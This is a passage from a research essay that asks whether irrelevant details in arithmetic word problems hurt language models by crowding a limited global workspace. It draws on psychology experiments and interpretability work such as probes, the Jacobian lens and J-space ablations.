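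Research on word problems gives similar results. K. Denise Muth (1984), in *Solving arithmetic word problems*, found that extra information made sixth-graders less accurate. Maria Chiara Passolunghi, Cesare Cornoldi and Stefania De Liberto (1999), in *Working memory and intrusions of irrelevant information in a group of specific poor problem solvers*, found that children who were bad at such problems remembered less relevant and more irrelevant information than children who were good at them.

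That is what we would expect if irrelevant details took up room that the relevant ones needed. But a child who doesn't understand a problem can't tell which details matter, and will probably remember the wrong ones for that reason alone. These studies show that people have the same trouble as language models, but they don't establish the cause.

### Six signatures

If a limited workspace is behind some case of interference, the theory leads one to expect six patterns.

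1. Interference grows with load. Suppose a workspace holds three contents and a problem needs three facts. With nothing else competing, they all fit. If one distractor competes on equal terms, all three facts get in only when the distractor is the one left out, which happens one time in four. With two distractors, it happens one time in ten. A real system would favour relevant facts and could reload a lost one, so its losses should be smaller. Difficulty counts as load too. According to Dehaene, in *Qu’est-ce que la conscience et quels sont ses mécanismes cérébraux ?*, the attentional blink should last longer when the first target is harder to process.

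2. A gain for one content is a loss for another. In the same example, whenever a distractor gets in, at least one fact is missing. Noise that degrades everything would not produce this trade-off. There is a complication, however. Baars (1988), in *Cognitive Theory of Consciousness*, points out that two simultaneous stimuli can fuse into a single experience if they are compatible, and compete if they are too different in place, time or quality. If that holds for ideas as well as for images, a distractor that fits the story might join the relevant facts without displacing any of them.

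3. Entry is all-or-none. This can be hard to see in averages. If people recall a price while busy and are off by $3 on average, every answer may be slightly wrong, or most may be exact and a few may be wild guesses. Ignition predicts the second pattern, so a test has to look at how individual trials are distributed. The visibility ratings from the attentional blink fit, because people rated the words they missed as completely invisible.

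4. A cue or a change of priority can recover the loser. Mashour and colleagues cite experiments in which a cue that came as late as 900 milliseconds after a flashed stimulus made people see it after all. But that stimulus would otherwise have been too weak to see, and no second task was crowding it out. Recovery shows that the information was still there. It doesn't show that a competitor was what had kept it out. A failure to recover it is also ambiguous, because something may have erased the buffer.

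5. Contents of unlike kinds interfere. Dehaene and Naccache expect unconscious processes to run in parallel unless they make contradictory demands on the same module. Two sums could therefore disrupt each other without any workspace, because both need whatever handles arithmetic. It is more informative if a sum interferes with a task that has nothing to do with numbers. The tone and the letter in the refractory-period experiment use different senses and can call for different kinds of response, but one still delays the other.

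6. Automatic tasks escape. Baars and McGovern report that consciously controlled tasks cause errors and delays in each other, but that this interference shrinks and can vanish once practice has made one or both of them automatic. A driver can talk on an empty road but has trouble keeping up an intense conversation in city traffic. When people first practise coming up with verbs to go with nouns, frontal areas linked to the workspace are active. Dehaene and Naccache note that this activity disappears once the task is routine, and returns as soon as new nouns appear.

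The last signature becomes circular if "automatic" just means "whatever escaped interference". Baars offers a way to avoid this. In some memory experiments, people search a short list in their heads for an item. After a lot of consistent practice, they search to the end of the list even if they have already found the item, whereas a voluntary search stops when it succeeds. Experimenters can use this difference to classify a task as automatic before they check whether anything interferes with it.

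Some of these signatures are more informative than others. Almost any theory predicts more errors with more load, including theories on which distractors just add noise. A trade-off between different kinds of content that leaves automatic tasks unaffected would be much harder to explain without some central limit.

### Data limits and resource limits

Changing priorities can also help identify the cause of a poor score. Donald Norman and Daniel Bobrow (1975), in *On data-limited and resource-limited processes*, distinguish two reasons why someone might do badly at a task. Performance is resource-limited if more effort or processing would improve it, and data-limited if it wouldn't, because the information coming in or stored in memory isn't good enough.

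Suppose someone adds up numbers they hear and gets 95% of the sums right. When they also have to remember a list of colours, their accuracy on the sums drops to 70%. The experimenter then asks them to prioritise the sums, and their accuracy rises to 93%, recovering 23 of the 25 lost points. They could evidently hear and add the numbers the whole time, so most of the loss came from how they divided their effort.

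Now suppose there are no colours to remember, but a loud radio is playing. Accuracy again falls from 95% to 70%, but this time it stays at 70% even when the person is asked to put the sums first. The radio drowns out some of the numbers, and the person can't recover them by trying harder.

Interference reduces performance by the same amount in both cases, and only the change of priority distinguishes them. In the first case, the information seems to have lost a competition for access, while in the second it seems to have been unavailable.

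If recall of the colours falls from 80% to 55% when the person switches priority to the sums, the two tasks are probably drawing on something they share. If it stays at 80%, the instruction must have helped in some other way, perhaps by making the person less careless. A single task can also have both kinds of limit. More effort may help up to a point, after which the quality of the information limits performance.

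Shi and colleagues gave a model something like a priority instruction when they told it to feel free to ignore irrelevant information, and it regained about a quarter of the accuracy it had lost to distractors. This doesn't show that a quarter of the loss was resource-limited and the rest data-limited. The instruction also hinted that the problem might contain something irrelevant, which is new information. And a model might fail to change its priorities when a prompt asks it to, in which case a small gain would be weak evidence of what it could have done.

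### Can tasks interfere without scarce capacity?

Some psychologists think that the idea of a scarce mental resource is a mistake. David Navon (1984), in *Resources: a theoretical soup stone?*, compares it to the stone in the folk tale about a traveller who claims to make soup from a stone but also adds vegetables and seasoning. Navon suspects that resources, like the stone, contribute nothing to explanations of interference. Theorists say that two tasks share a resource if they interfere and use different resources if they don't, so it is hard to see what result could count against the idea.

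Navon also has an explanation for the priority effect. People who are told that one task matters more may put less effort into the other because they think the experimenter wants them to. Their scores would then trade off even if they could have kept up their performance on both tasks. In the example with the sums, this would explain why recall of the colours fell, but not why performance on the sums got worse in the first place.

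Navon suggests that the results of one task can interfere with another. Navon and Jeff Miller tested this in *Role of outcome conflict in dual-task interference* (1987) by asking people to search for one category of word in one place and a different category in another. People were slower when a word in one place was relevant to the search they were doing in the other. The conflict depended on what the words meant for the two tasks, which a general shortage of capacity would not explain.

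Alan Allport (1987), in *Selection for action*, traces the need for selection to the limits of physical action. Someone picking apples may see dozens within reach, but each movement of the hand has to follow the position of just one. If the others influenced the hand, it would end up somewhere between them. The picker has enough visual capacity but still has to select in order to act coherently. Odmar Neumann (1987), in *Beyond capacity*, similarly reverses the usual explanation by arguing that people's capacity looks limited because they select, and that without selection their behaviour would be chaotic.

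These objections fit word problems well. A solver has to settle on one number of bars of soap, so if "one every two months" and "one every ten months" suggest different numbers, it has to reject at least one, however much capacity it has. The kiwi problem fits even better, because the irrelevant five doesn't seem to have displaced anything relevant, so the second signature is missing.

A workspace theorist can accept much of this. In workspace theory, the bottleneck arises because some workspace neurons are active while the rest are inhibited, so the theory doesn't need a mental resource that gets used up. This exclusivity may well serve to keep behaviour coherent. On that reading, workspace theory describes the mechanism behind a bottleneck whose purpose Allport and Neumann explain.

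A workspace theorist can also point to interference that occurs when no actions conflict. In the attentional blink, people typically report both targets after the stream ends, so they don't have to make two responses at once. In the version with words, Dehaene and colleagues note that people made similar movements whether or not they had seen the second word, but strong frontal and parietal activity appeared only when they had seen it.

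This reply is reasonable, but it makes interference weaker evidence for a workspace. If the workspace is exclusive because behaviour has to be coherent, other mechanisms that keep behaviour coherent could produce the same interference without broadcasting anything. Baars discusses slips, which are errors people make despite knowing better. One person, after several knocks at the office door that morning, picked up a ringing phone and bellowed "Come in". The person knew how to answer a phone, but that knowledge did not affect the response in time. Baars cites the view that such slips come from competition between specialised action routines, and those routines can compete without a workspace.

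Irrelevant material can also have an effect without entering the workspace. Baars and McGovern describe experiments in which people hear one message in each ear and follow only one. If the ignored message contains the word "money", they are more likely to take "bank" in the other message to mean a financial institution. But people do not take in the meaning of longer passages in the ignored ear. So even a distractor that changes someone's interpretation may not have taken up any of the workspace's capacity.

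The attentional blink is also a less secure example than it looks. In *The attentional blink*, Vincent Di Lollo and colleagues (2005) showed people three targets in a row. If the first target used up a scarce resource, people should have had trouble with the third. They didn't when all three items belonged to the same category, but they did miss the third target when the middle item came from a different category. Di Lollo and colleagues concluded that the odd item disrupts the filter people use to select targets. If so, the blink, one of the best human examples of a bottleneck, may be partly a failure to keep out a distractor.

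Global neuronal workspace theory remains contested. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Cogitate Consortium, 2025) tested predictions that the theory's supporters and rivals had agreed on in advance, and mostly did not find the burst of ignition that the theory predicted when a picture disappeared.

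## Is the relevant information still available to a distracted model?

A model that answers the soap problem wrongly may still have, in some sense, the fact that a bar lasts two months. The model could have used the fact if it was available but lost a competition with other information, but not if it was unavailable. However, a model can "have" a fact in several ways, and some of these might still hold after a failure.

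An observer might be able to decode the fact from the model's internal activity. The model might state the fact when asked, or use it in a different task, such as working out when Maria next needs to go shopping. Or it might use the fact in the task it was set, by counting six bars a year.

| What might survive | What it looks like in the soap problem | Does missing availability rule it out? |
|---|---|---|
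| The fact is decodable | An observer can recover "two months" from the model's activity | No |
| The model can state it | Asked how long a bar lasts, the model answers correctly | Usually, but a narrow routine could produce the answer |
| The model can use it in another task | It works out when Maria will run out of soap | Yes |
| The model uses it in this task | It counts six bars a year | No, because a narrow routine could do this too |

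If a fact is unavailable to a distracted model, that most clearly rules out using it in other tasks, because the model's general reasoning can't draw on it. The model's statements are harder to interpret. If it repeats that a bar lasts two months, that shows very little, because it can copy the sentence from its input. A correct statement about something the model has to work out, such as whether a condition matters to the question, is more informative.

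Timing matters as well, since a correct statement in a separate run doesn't show that the fact was available during the failure.

### Readable but unused

Researchers usually use a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a fact from a model's activity, to test whether information is decodable. A successful probe shows that the activity contains information about the fact. But the residual stream starts out encoding the token at each position, so every number in the soap problem is decodable somewhere. A probe can also compute something that the model never computed.

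Vision-language models show that decodability can be weak evidence that a model can use the information. These models typically combine a vision encoder, which turns an image into lists of numbers, with a language model that answers questions about the image. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) compared whole models with their encoders. In one task, the model is given a photo with a dot on it and a second photo of the same scene with four labelled dots. It has to choose the dot that marks the same point, although the light or the viewpoint has changed.

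The researchers first solved this without the language model, by choosing the dot whose numbers in the encoder were most similar. With the DINOv2 encoder, they got 81.9% right, while the complete model built on that encoder got 17%, which is worse than guessing. They could also solve the tasks from activity in most of the language model's layers, so the information was still present there.

No one had added a distractor, so this looks like missing availability. Tuning the prompt on 1,000 examples barely helped, while training the language model itself on the task helped more than training the other parts. It seems that the language model had not learned to use what the encoder supplied. This weighs against the explanation that habits from text were competing with the image, although the models' answers followed much the same pattern when the image was blank. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues blame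 training that concentrates on turning visual information into text. They argue that these models can reason only about visual things that match concepts they have in language, which rules out things without names, such as an arbitrary point on a wall.

So even if a probe recovered the two months from a distracted model, the model might still be unable to use them. A better test is to change the activity and see whether the answer changes. Huang and Wang (2026) did this in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* with concepts they had read from vision-language models, and could redirect answers that took several steps of reasoning. They also followed one model through training and found that concepts became readable early, but the model only later became reliable at selecting the ones a question called for. A model can therefore contain readable information while still being bad at picking out the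 relevant parts.

Some visual failures look more like lost competition. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used images in which people had marked the region containing the answer. The models' deeper layers attended more to that region than to the rest of the image, even when the model answered wrongly. Using this attention to highlight the region improved accuracy in four model families without further training. The highlight acts somewhat like the late cues that psychologists use to recover a missed stimulus. However, a highlighted image is also a new and easier input, and attention shows only where a model retrieved information from, not what it retrieved.

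### Which quantities does the answer need?

For maths problems, the most useful probe tests whether a model's activity separates the quantities needed for the answer from those that aren't. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on synthetic problems that contain both kinds. In a simplified example, X is 3 + 2, E is 3 + X, Y is X + 2, and the question asks for Y, which depends on X but not on E.

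The researchers gave a trained model the problem and the question, added the name of one quantity, and trained a probe to predict whether the answer depended on that quantity. Before the model had written any of its solution, the probe was right more than 99% of the time on problems like those in training. The models also almost never calculated a quantity they didn't need.

The models included unneeded quantities more often when the researchers changed which quantity the question asked about, which produced an unfamiliar kind of problem. In one set of these problems, the models' correct solutions included 1,280 unneeded quantities. The probe correctly classified about 90% of all quantities in the set, but it classified only 262 of those 1,280 as unneeded. So in about four out of five cases, the model's activity already represented the quantity as needed before the model started to write.

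These solutions were correct, so the needed quantities were still available. The error was in separating relevant quantities from irrelevant ones. If that happens in larger models, a probe for only the relevant facts will not detect the problem.

The models also processed the irrelevant quantities extensively. Ye and colleagues could decode which quantities depended on which with about 99% accuracy before the question appeared, including quantities the answer didn't need. This processing did little harm, but unneeded quantities had appeared throughout the models' training. The models were also small and solved only these problems, so it is unclear how much of this applies to general-purpose models.

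### Asking the model what is irrelevant

A model may also be able to identify which conditions in a problem are irrelevant. Shi and colleagues instructed models to ignore irrelevant information but didn't specify which information was irrelevant. In *Instructing Large Language Models to Identify and Ignore Irrelevant Conditions*, Wu, Shen and Jiang (2024) had the model identify it first. A separate program shortlists conditions that have little in common with the question or with the other conditions. The model then judges, in a separate prompt for each shortlisted condition, whether it matters to the solution. Finally, the model solves the problem with these judgments at the start of the prompt.

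With chain-of-thought prompting, this raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy on two-step GSM-IC problems from 87% to 92.7%, and on longer ones from 82% to 88.6%. Wu and colleagues also report identifying 98.6% of irrelevant conditions, but that figure describes the shortlist, which included two thirds of all conditions. Accuracy also rose, to 89.2% and 84.8%, when the researchers deleted the conditions that the model had called irrelevant. This is better evidence that the model's verdicts were often right, because frequent mistakes would have made many problems unsolvable.

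The model could often state which condition was irrelevant, even though it sometimes used such conditions when solving problems. This makes it less likely that the information was unavailable to the model. But a question about a single condition is much easier than the whole problem, and it directs the model to what it might otherwise overlook.

The verdicts sorted the conditions, but they also contained some of the reasoning needed to solve the problems. In one problem, Megan had the lead role in 80% of her 100 plays, and the question is how many times she did not. One verdict's explanation of why a condition is irrelevant includes the calculation of the answer, 20. When an older model, text-davinci-003, had to answer two-step problems without showing its working, adding the verdicts raised its accuracy from 22.8% to 82.6%. Much of that gain probably came from the reasoning in the verdicts.

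Distractors can affect the verdicts too. The Megan problem mentions that Tom bought tickets for 300 plays, and another verdict gave 60 as the answer based on this number.

A model's judgments of relevance are an imperfect guide to what information it will use, because it can use even a condition that it has just labelled irrelevant. In one problem, GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled a cobbler's Friday hours irrelevant to how many pairs of shoes he can mend in a week. When it solved the full problem with this label in its context, it counted the Friday hours and correctly answered 105.

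Results from newer models have not entirely settled this question. In the 2026 rerun of the NoOp test, GPT-5.5 rejected many clauses that Claude Opus accepted as irrelevant. The clauses were often ambiguous, but the disagreement means that a model's judgment can't be used as the answer key.

### Was the target lost or the distractor added?

In another of Wu and colleagues' problems, Granger buys 12 cans of Spam at $3 each, 3 jars of peanut butter at $5 each and 4 loaves of bread at $2 each. The problem also mentions that Jack owns five bottles of water worth $2 each. Granger paid $59, but the model answered $69 under three prompting methods, including one that told it to feel free to ignore irrelevant conditions.

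In all three wrong solutions, the model correctly calculates $36 for the Spam, $15 for the peanut butter and $8 for the bread, but then adds $10 for the water. It used every fact about Granger's shopping, so none of those facts lost a competition for access. The only relevant fact it failed to use is that the water belongs to Jack.

That fact was trivially decodable because it was in the text of the problem. A more interesting question is whether the model's internal activity still separated Jack's water from Granger's shopping when the model added up the bill. The researchers couldn't check this because they used OpenAI's models through a public interface.

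In two of the three wrong solutions, the model also wrote that Jack owned the water, just before charging Granger for it.

One way to test whether the model could use the fact in another task would be to ask which items Granger should carry home. A model that left out the water would be using the fact that it was Jack's. The experiment didn't include such a question, though it would be surprising if a model that had just written this fact down couldn't answer it.

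The model didn't use the fact in the task itself. It did reach the correct answer, $59, when the prompt included verdicts on the conditions and eight worked examples, so it could solve the problem.

This is hard to describe as relevant information being displaced, because the model had already written down the fact about Jack when it made the mistake. A workspace theorist could reply that writing a fact down doesn't keep it in the workspace, and that the running total had displaced it by then. But a simpler explanation is that the model treated every price in the problem as part of the bill. The soap problem is different, because in one version the distractor (the neighbour's ten months) replaced the relevant number (Maria's two).

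*Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on how often distractors appear in models' answers. The researchers added irrelevant details to the images in 506 questions, and people checked that the correct answers had not changed. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 81.6% to 78.1%. It mentioned the added detail in 53.4% of its wrong answers but only 9.1% of its right ones, and the other nine models showed the same pattern to varying degrees.

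GPT-5 gave about 110 wrong answers, nearly 60 of which mentioned the distractor, but its total number of errors rose by only about 18. Unless the distractors also turned many wrong answers into right ones, many of the answers that mention them would have been wrong anyway. The presence of a distractor in the reasoning therefore doesn't show that it caused the error. Perhaps a model that can't find the solution is more likely to mention whatever else is in the picture.

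Nearly half of GPT-5's wrong answers never mentioned the distractor. Mentioning it doesn't necessarily cause an error either. The standard version of Qwen3-VL-8B mentioned the distractor in 35% of its correct answers and lost only 1.2 points of accuracy. Researchers would also need to record whether each answer used the relevant evidence to find out whether the distractor displaced it. An answer that includes both is like the $69 bill, while an answer that includes only the distractor would be a better candidate for a case where the relevant evidence lost the competition.

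### Looking inside a distracted failure

The most direct evidence about failures on maths problems comes from *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, in which Zhongdi Qu and Carla Gomes studied Llama-3.3-70B. The model solved 95% of their original problems, 89.8% with a neutral clause added, and 78% with a distracting clause that contained the same numbers.

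Qu and Gomes took problems that the model solved with the neutral clause but failed with the distracting one. One layer at a time, they replaced the model's activity at the words of the distracting version with its activity from the neutral version. At layer 22 of 80 or earlier, this replacement made the right answer as likely as in the neutral version. By layer 36, it had almost no effect. When two problems differed only in their numbers, a similar replacement lost most of its effect later, at layer 40. They conclude that the distractor disrupts the choice of operations, before the model fits particular numbers into its plan.

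That matches the Granger mistake, which uses the right numbers but includes one step too many. However, the result mainly shows when the model detects the difference between the two clauses, not whether the needed numbers remained intact afterward. The researchers trained probes to decode those numbers but ran them only on problems the model had solved.

Another of their experiments is better evidence that the information survives. They found 134 attention heads whose attention to the distracting clause made the model less likely to start writing about it. Doubling the output of these heads corrected 51% of the failures. The model got the same problem text and no hint, so in those cases it evidently still had the information it needed to reach the right answer.

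Doubling the output of a similar number of random heads corrected 19% of the failures, which suggests that some failures were near misses. More surprisingly, doubling the heads that pushed the model towards the distractor corrected 33%, so the improvement can't come only from suppressing the distractor. Both groups of heads also matter for ordinary problems. With the 134 heads switched off, the model solved only 47% of the problems it had previously got right, so doubling them may simply strengthen planning in general.

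These corrections make it unlikely that the model entirely lacked the information. But they don't show that the information was available for general use, because a narrow routine for solving word problems could also work better after such a change.

### What remains untested

A distracted model's wrong solution can still contain the correct quantities, and changing the model's internals can sometimes recover the right answer from the same text. Models can also often identify an irrelevant condition when asked about it separately. But none of these experiments tests whether a model could use the relevant fact for something else while a distractor is causing it to fail.

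Researchers could test whether a distracted model can still use the relevant fact by stopping the model just before its mistake and making several copies of it in that state. They could ask one copy for the fact, give another a different task that depends on it, and let a third continue to the wrong answer. They could also use a probe to look for the fact in every copy. Psychologists can't do this with a person, because asking one question changes how the person will answer the next.

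Because the original problem stays in the model's input, a copy that answers correctly may have retrieved the fact from the text again, as a person might by looking back at the page. To find out what the model still had available without rereading, the researchers would also have to stop it from attending to the sentence that states the fact.

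## Do contents compete for limited space inside a language model?

We can't tell from a wrong answer whether a distractor pushed a relevant fact aside or the model still had the fact and misused it, but looking inside the model can sometimes reveal more. In July 2026, a team at Anthropic published a method for listing the words that a model is poised to say at each point in a text, and used it to test how much a model can hold in this form at once.

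Some contents seem to compete for limited space. Unrelated words soon replace each other, and a silent calculation and another concept are rarely both represented at the same point in the text. But the losses in performance were modest, and the experiments used word lists, copying tasks and general questions instead of problems with distractors, so the effect of an irrelevant sentence can only be inferred from them.

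### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues use a method they call the Jacobian lens to translate the residual stream partway through a model, which nobody can read directly, into words. The lens estimates which words the residual stream makes the model more likely to say, either next or later in the text.

For each layer ℓ, the researchers calculate:

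J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and text position t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream at the final layer, at the same position or a later one. Both are lists of numbers. The fraction is a Jacobian matrix, a grid that shows how much a tiny change in each number in the first list would change each number in the second. E is the average over positions and over 1,000 samples of ordinary text.

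The average matters because the same change can have different effects in different texts. If a change makes the model more likely to say "soap" in one text and equally less likely to say it in another, the effects cancel out. A change that favours "soap" in most texts still shows an effect after averaging, so the lens separates a general readiness to say a word from effects specific to one text.

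To read the stream at a particular point, the researchers then calculate:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Multiplying the stream by J_ℓ estimates what the stream contributes to the final layer. The norm step rescales the result, and W_U converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model uses these last two steps to produce its next token. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and sorting them gives a ranked list of tokens.

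For example, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the text "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". In the middle layers, the lens showed "spider", which appears in neither the text nor the answer. When they replaced the spider pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 prompts that required an unspoken step like this, swapping the pattern produced the expected new answer 70% of the time. So in at least most of these cases, the model was using what the lens displayed.

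### The J-space

The lens gives every token its own direction in the residual stream. The J-space is the set of all patterns formed by adding together a small number of these directions in positive amounts. The number must be small because there are more tokens than dimensions in the stream, so an unlimited mixture could match far too much of what the stream contains. The limit is usually 25 directions.

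Content in the J-space seems to be available for many uses. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, describes replacing "France" with "China" in prompts about the country's capital, language, continent and currency. The same replacement changed all four answers to the right ones for China. In a larger test with several kinds of concept, 76 of 192 swaps worked. Nearly all the swaps between countries succeeded, but swaps between number words worked only when the researchers doubled the strength of the swap.

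The model can also use information without the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues showed it Spanish passages and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when it only had to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish.

This resembles the prediction that a workspace's limits don't affect automatic tasks. However, the researchers suggest that "automatic" could be defined as not needing the J-space, which would make the prediction circular.

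### How many words fit?

The researchers first estimated how full the J-space usually is. They rebuilt the residual stream from J-space directions, adding one at a time until another direction helped no more than a random one would. In the middle layers, this typically took about 25 directions. Together they accounted for less than a tenth of the variation in the stream, so most of what the model represents lies outside the J-space.

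The figure of 25 is a weak guide to capacity, though. It measures how many directions are usually active, and more may be able to be active at once. Several directions may also represent a single idea.

Lists of words provide a better test because they keep adding content. The researchers gave the model lists of 80 words and applied the lens at each comma. They counted a word as present if it ranked in the top 25 in at least one middle layer. When the words were unrelated, only about six of the words already read were present at any comma, however long the list was. The most recent words were present and the earlier ones had dropped out. Only one or two were present in any single layer, so the total of six depends on different layers holding different words.

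Related words behaved very differently. After the model had read only "shark", the lens already showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". In lists from a single category, nearly all 80 words were present within the first few items, including words the model hadn't reached yet. More than 25 words can count as present because different words can reach the top 25 in different layers. Gurnee and colleagues think the model was representing the category, which the lens displayed as many of its member words, rather than remembering 80 separate items.

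A new category quickly replaced the old one. When a list of eight animals continued with colours, colour words dominated after one colour, and most of the animals had gone. In lists made of four blocks of 20 words, each category stayed throughout its block and disappeared within a few words of the next block starting. Words in the same block could remain long after the model had read them, so the researchers conclude that the new category, rather than the passage of text, removed the old words.

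This looks like competition for space, but there are other possible explanations. Only 25 words can be in the top 25, so if colour words rise, animal words must fall, even if their own activity hasn't changed. The readout may also have changed because the model's predictions changed. The lens is built to pick out words the model is disposed to output, and the next word is likely to be an animal after eight animals but a colour after a colour.

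The result for unrelated words doesn't rule out fading. If each word faded after about six more, the count would also stay flat at six. Related words could last longer because the model keeps predicting them. Putting meaningless filler between unrelated words would help distinguish fading from competition, because fading would remove the old words after the same amount of text, whereas competition should let them stay until something replaced them.

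A displaced word isn't lost to the model, because transformer attention can retrieve it from the position where the model read it. Gurnee and colleagues point out that human working memory has no such perfect record. The limit in a language model therefore applies to what is active at one position, and the model can bring back old content if something prompts it to.

In tests by Shi and colleagues, accuracy on word problems was much lower with on-topic distractors than with off-topic ones. If new topics displace old ones, one might expect the opposite. The list results suggest a possible reason, although they were not designed to test it. An off-topic sentence may displace the facts of the problem only until the question brings back the original topic, which then displaces the distractor. A related distractor could stay alongside the relevant facts until the model answers. In that case, distraction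 would come from a failure to separate the two rather than from a lack of room.

### Two tasks at once

One experiment resembles the dual-task studies that psychologists use. The model had to copy a sentence about a painting while concentrating on two other things, which were citrus fruits and farm animals in one version, and citrus fruits and the calculation 3² − 2 in the other. The researchers applied the lens to the copied words and checked which of the two tasks appeared at each position.

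They then measured how often one task was in the lens's top ten at positions where the other was too. To estimate the chance rate, they used readouts of the second task from a different prompt, in which the model had only that task to think about. The two concepts shared positions at a rate of 0.46, against 0.53 expected by chance. Gurnee and colleagues treat these rates as practically the same, which means that holding one concept did little to keep the other out. A concept and the answer to the sum shared positions at a rate of only 0.09, against 0.29 by chance.

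In one example, citrus words appeared while the model was copying part of "crookedly", and the answer to the sum appeared at "on". The model seems to have alternated between the tasks, which usually left room for both somewhere in the sentence. The answer to the sum reached the top five on 95% of trials when the sum was the only extra task, and on 72% when the model also had to hold a concept. Combining the two tasks affected the concept less than the sum.

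Of all the results, this one fits a bottleneck best. Fruit and arithmetic have little in common, so a clash within a specialised arithmetic circuit is an unlikely explanation. But the fall from 95% to 72% is in how often the answer appeared in the model's internal activity, not in accuracy, since the model only had to write out the sentence. Dehaene and Naccache's 2026 commentary describes the result as a moderate decline in performance, which makes it sound more like human dual-task interference than it is.

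The model may also avoid most of the interference because it has many positions. A person with two decisions to make has to delay one of them, which slows the response. A model that is copying a sentence can do the second task at the next word. Even a quite strict limit on each position could therefore cause few mistakes.

In word problems, an irrelevant detail should presumably do little harm if the model merely represents it, and more if it prompts a calculation. The neighbour's purchases every ten months might prompt one, but someone's shoe size probably wouldn't. However, the experiment never paired two calculations, the combination most relevant here. A useful test would also need other pairs of equally hard tasks, to rule out interference within the arithmetic circuits.

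### All-or-none choices

Workspace theory also predicts that content enters the workspace suddenly and completely. To look for something similar, the researchers gave the model artificially ambiguous words. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, so they could blend the numbers for two countries, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other. They put the blend into sentences like "My sister has always wanted to visit ___" and varied the proportions gradually. They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences.

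In the early layers, the model's activity changed smoothly with the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the model, the activity stayed close to one country's pattern until the blend reached a certain proportion, then switched abruptly to the other's. With the most ambiguous blend, the middle layers usually favoured one country on each trial rather than falling halfway between the two. Activity in the J-space split in this way earlier than the rest.

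The blended-word result is the kind of pattern ignition would produce. In their first draft, Dehaene and Naccache wrote that ignition had not yet been shown in the model, and they added this result when Anthropic ran further analyses. They had proposed a somewhat different test, in which researchers would show a model an image at various levels of contrast and check whether the image suddenly enters the J-space. The blended-word result shows how the model chooses between two readings of one word, not whether a weak content gets in. Gurnee and colleagues say it is unclear whether the competition they observed mirrors ignition in the brain.

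The result is even weaker evidence about competition for limited room. The two countries were rival answers to a single question, and even a system with unlimited capacity would do well to pick one. An irrelevant sentence normally has its own clear words, so the model can read both "two" and "ten" without choosing between them. It might have to make a similar choice later, about which number of months applies to Maria's soap. If that choice is all-or-none, the model should use two or ten and almost never an average of six. But models usually copy numbers from the text, so this pattern would be only weak evidence for a workspace.

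### Mentioning a concept and ruling it out

A distractor must enter the J-space before it can compete for room there, and it enters easily. Gurnee and colleagues again had models copy an unrelated sentence, and varied what the prompt said about a concept or a sum. The target almost never appeared at the top of the lens's list during the copying when the prompt didn't mention it. Mentioning it without any instruction put it there on most trials, and explicitly telling the model to concentrate on it raised the rate only slightly.

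When the models were told not to think about the target, it appeared about as often as when it was only mentioned. When they were told it was irrelevant to the task, it appeared much less often than after a mention in every model tested, but the rate stayed above zero. Anthropic compares this to people who are told not to think about a white bear and then do.

An irrelevant sentence in a word problem is roughly a bare mention, so these results suggest that its content will often enter the J-space even if the model never uses it. They also suggest that the best instruction would name the material and say that it is irrelevant. Wu and colleagues' verdicts on particular conditions did something like this, but they also contained parts of the solution, so we can't attribute their benefit to better control of a workspace.

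A model's task also affects which contents enter the J-space. In another experiment, the same passage followed one of two requests. When the model had to predict the next word, "past" never appeared in the lens, although the model correctly continued in the past tense. When it was asked when the events took place, "past" appeared as it read the passage. Most word problems put the question last, so the model reads every detail before it knows which ones it will need. If the J-space matters for distraction, moving the question to the start should make irrelevant details less likely to enter it. Researchers could test this with fairly little effort by checking the lens and the answers together.

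### Silent and written arithmetic

To find out which tasks depend on the J-space, the researchers removed the ten most active J-space directions at every position, across a range of layers. They kept any direction for a word the model was about to say, since removing those would have prevented it from answering. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that needed an unspoken intermediate step, and was close to zero under the most extensive removal. The model could still answer multiple-choice questions and find facts in a passage about as well as before.

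Arithmetic word problems fell in between. On GSM8K, the dataset most of the distractor benchmarks are built from, the removal hurt the model's performance much less when it wrote out a chain of thought than when it had to answer immediately. Gurnee and colleagues explain that writing puts intermediate results in the text, so the model doesn't have to hold them in the J-space.

If this is right, a crowded J-space should cause more distraction when a model answers immediately than when it works through the problem in writing. Many of the distractor experiments let the model write out its reasoning, including the one in which GPT-3.5-Turbo added the cost of Jack's water to Granger's shopping bill. The relevant amounts were all in the text, so it seems unlikely that the model made this mistake because it had no room for them, though it might still have needed the J-space to work out which amounts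 belonged together.

The same experiment gives another reason not to conclude much from a distracted model's ability to repeat that a bar of soap lasts two months. Finding a fact in a passage doesn't seem to need much of the J-space.

### Looking for a distractor with the lens

The next step is to apply the lens to pairs of word problems, one with a neutral clause and one with a distracting clause of the same length. If the distractor displaces relevant facts, those facts should become less active in the J-space as the distractor becomes more active, and this should happen more often when the model answers incorrectly than when it answers correctly. Restoring the displaced fact should then correct the answer. If the fact stays active throughout a failure, displacement would be a poor explanation for it.

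Maths problems are an awkward choice for this test, however. The lens did show 21, then 42, then 49 as the model worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, but number words worked worst of all the concepts in the swaps described above. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may handle small numbers outside the J-space, or that its concept of a number may not match the direction for the word. In either case, the lens might not show "two" even when the model is using it.

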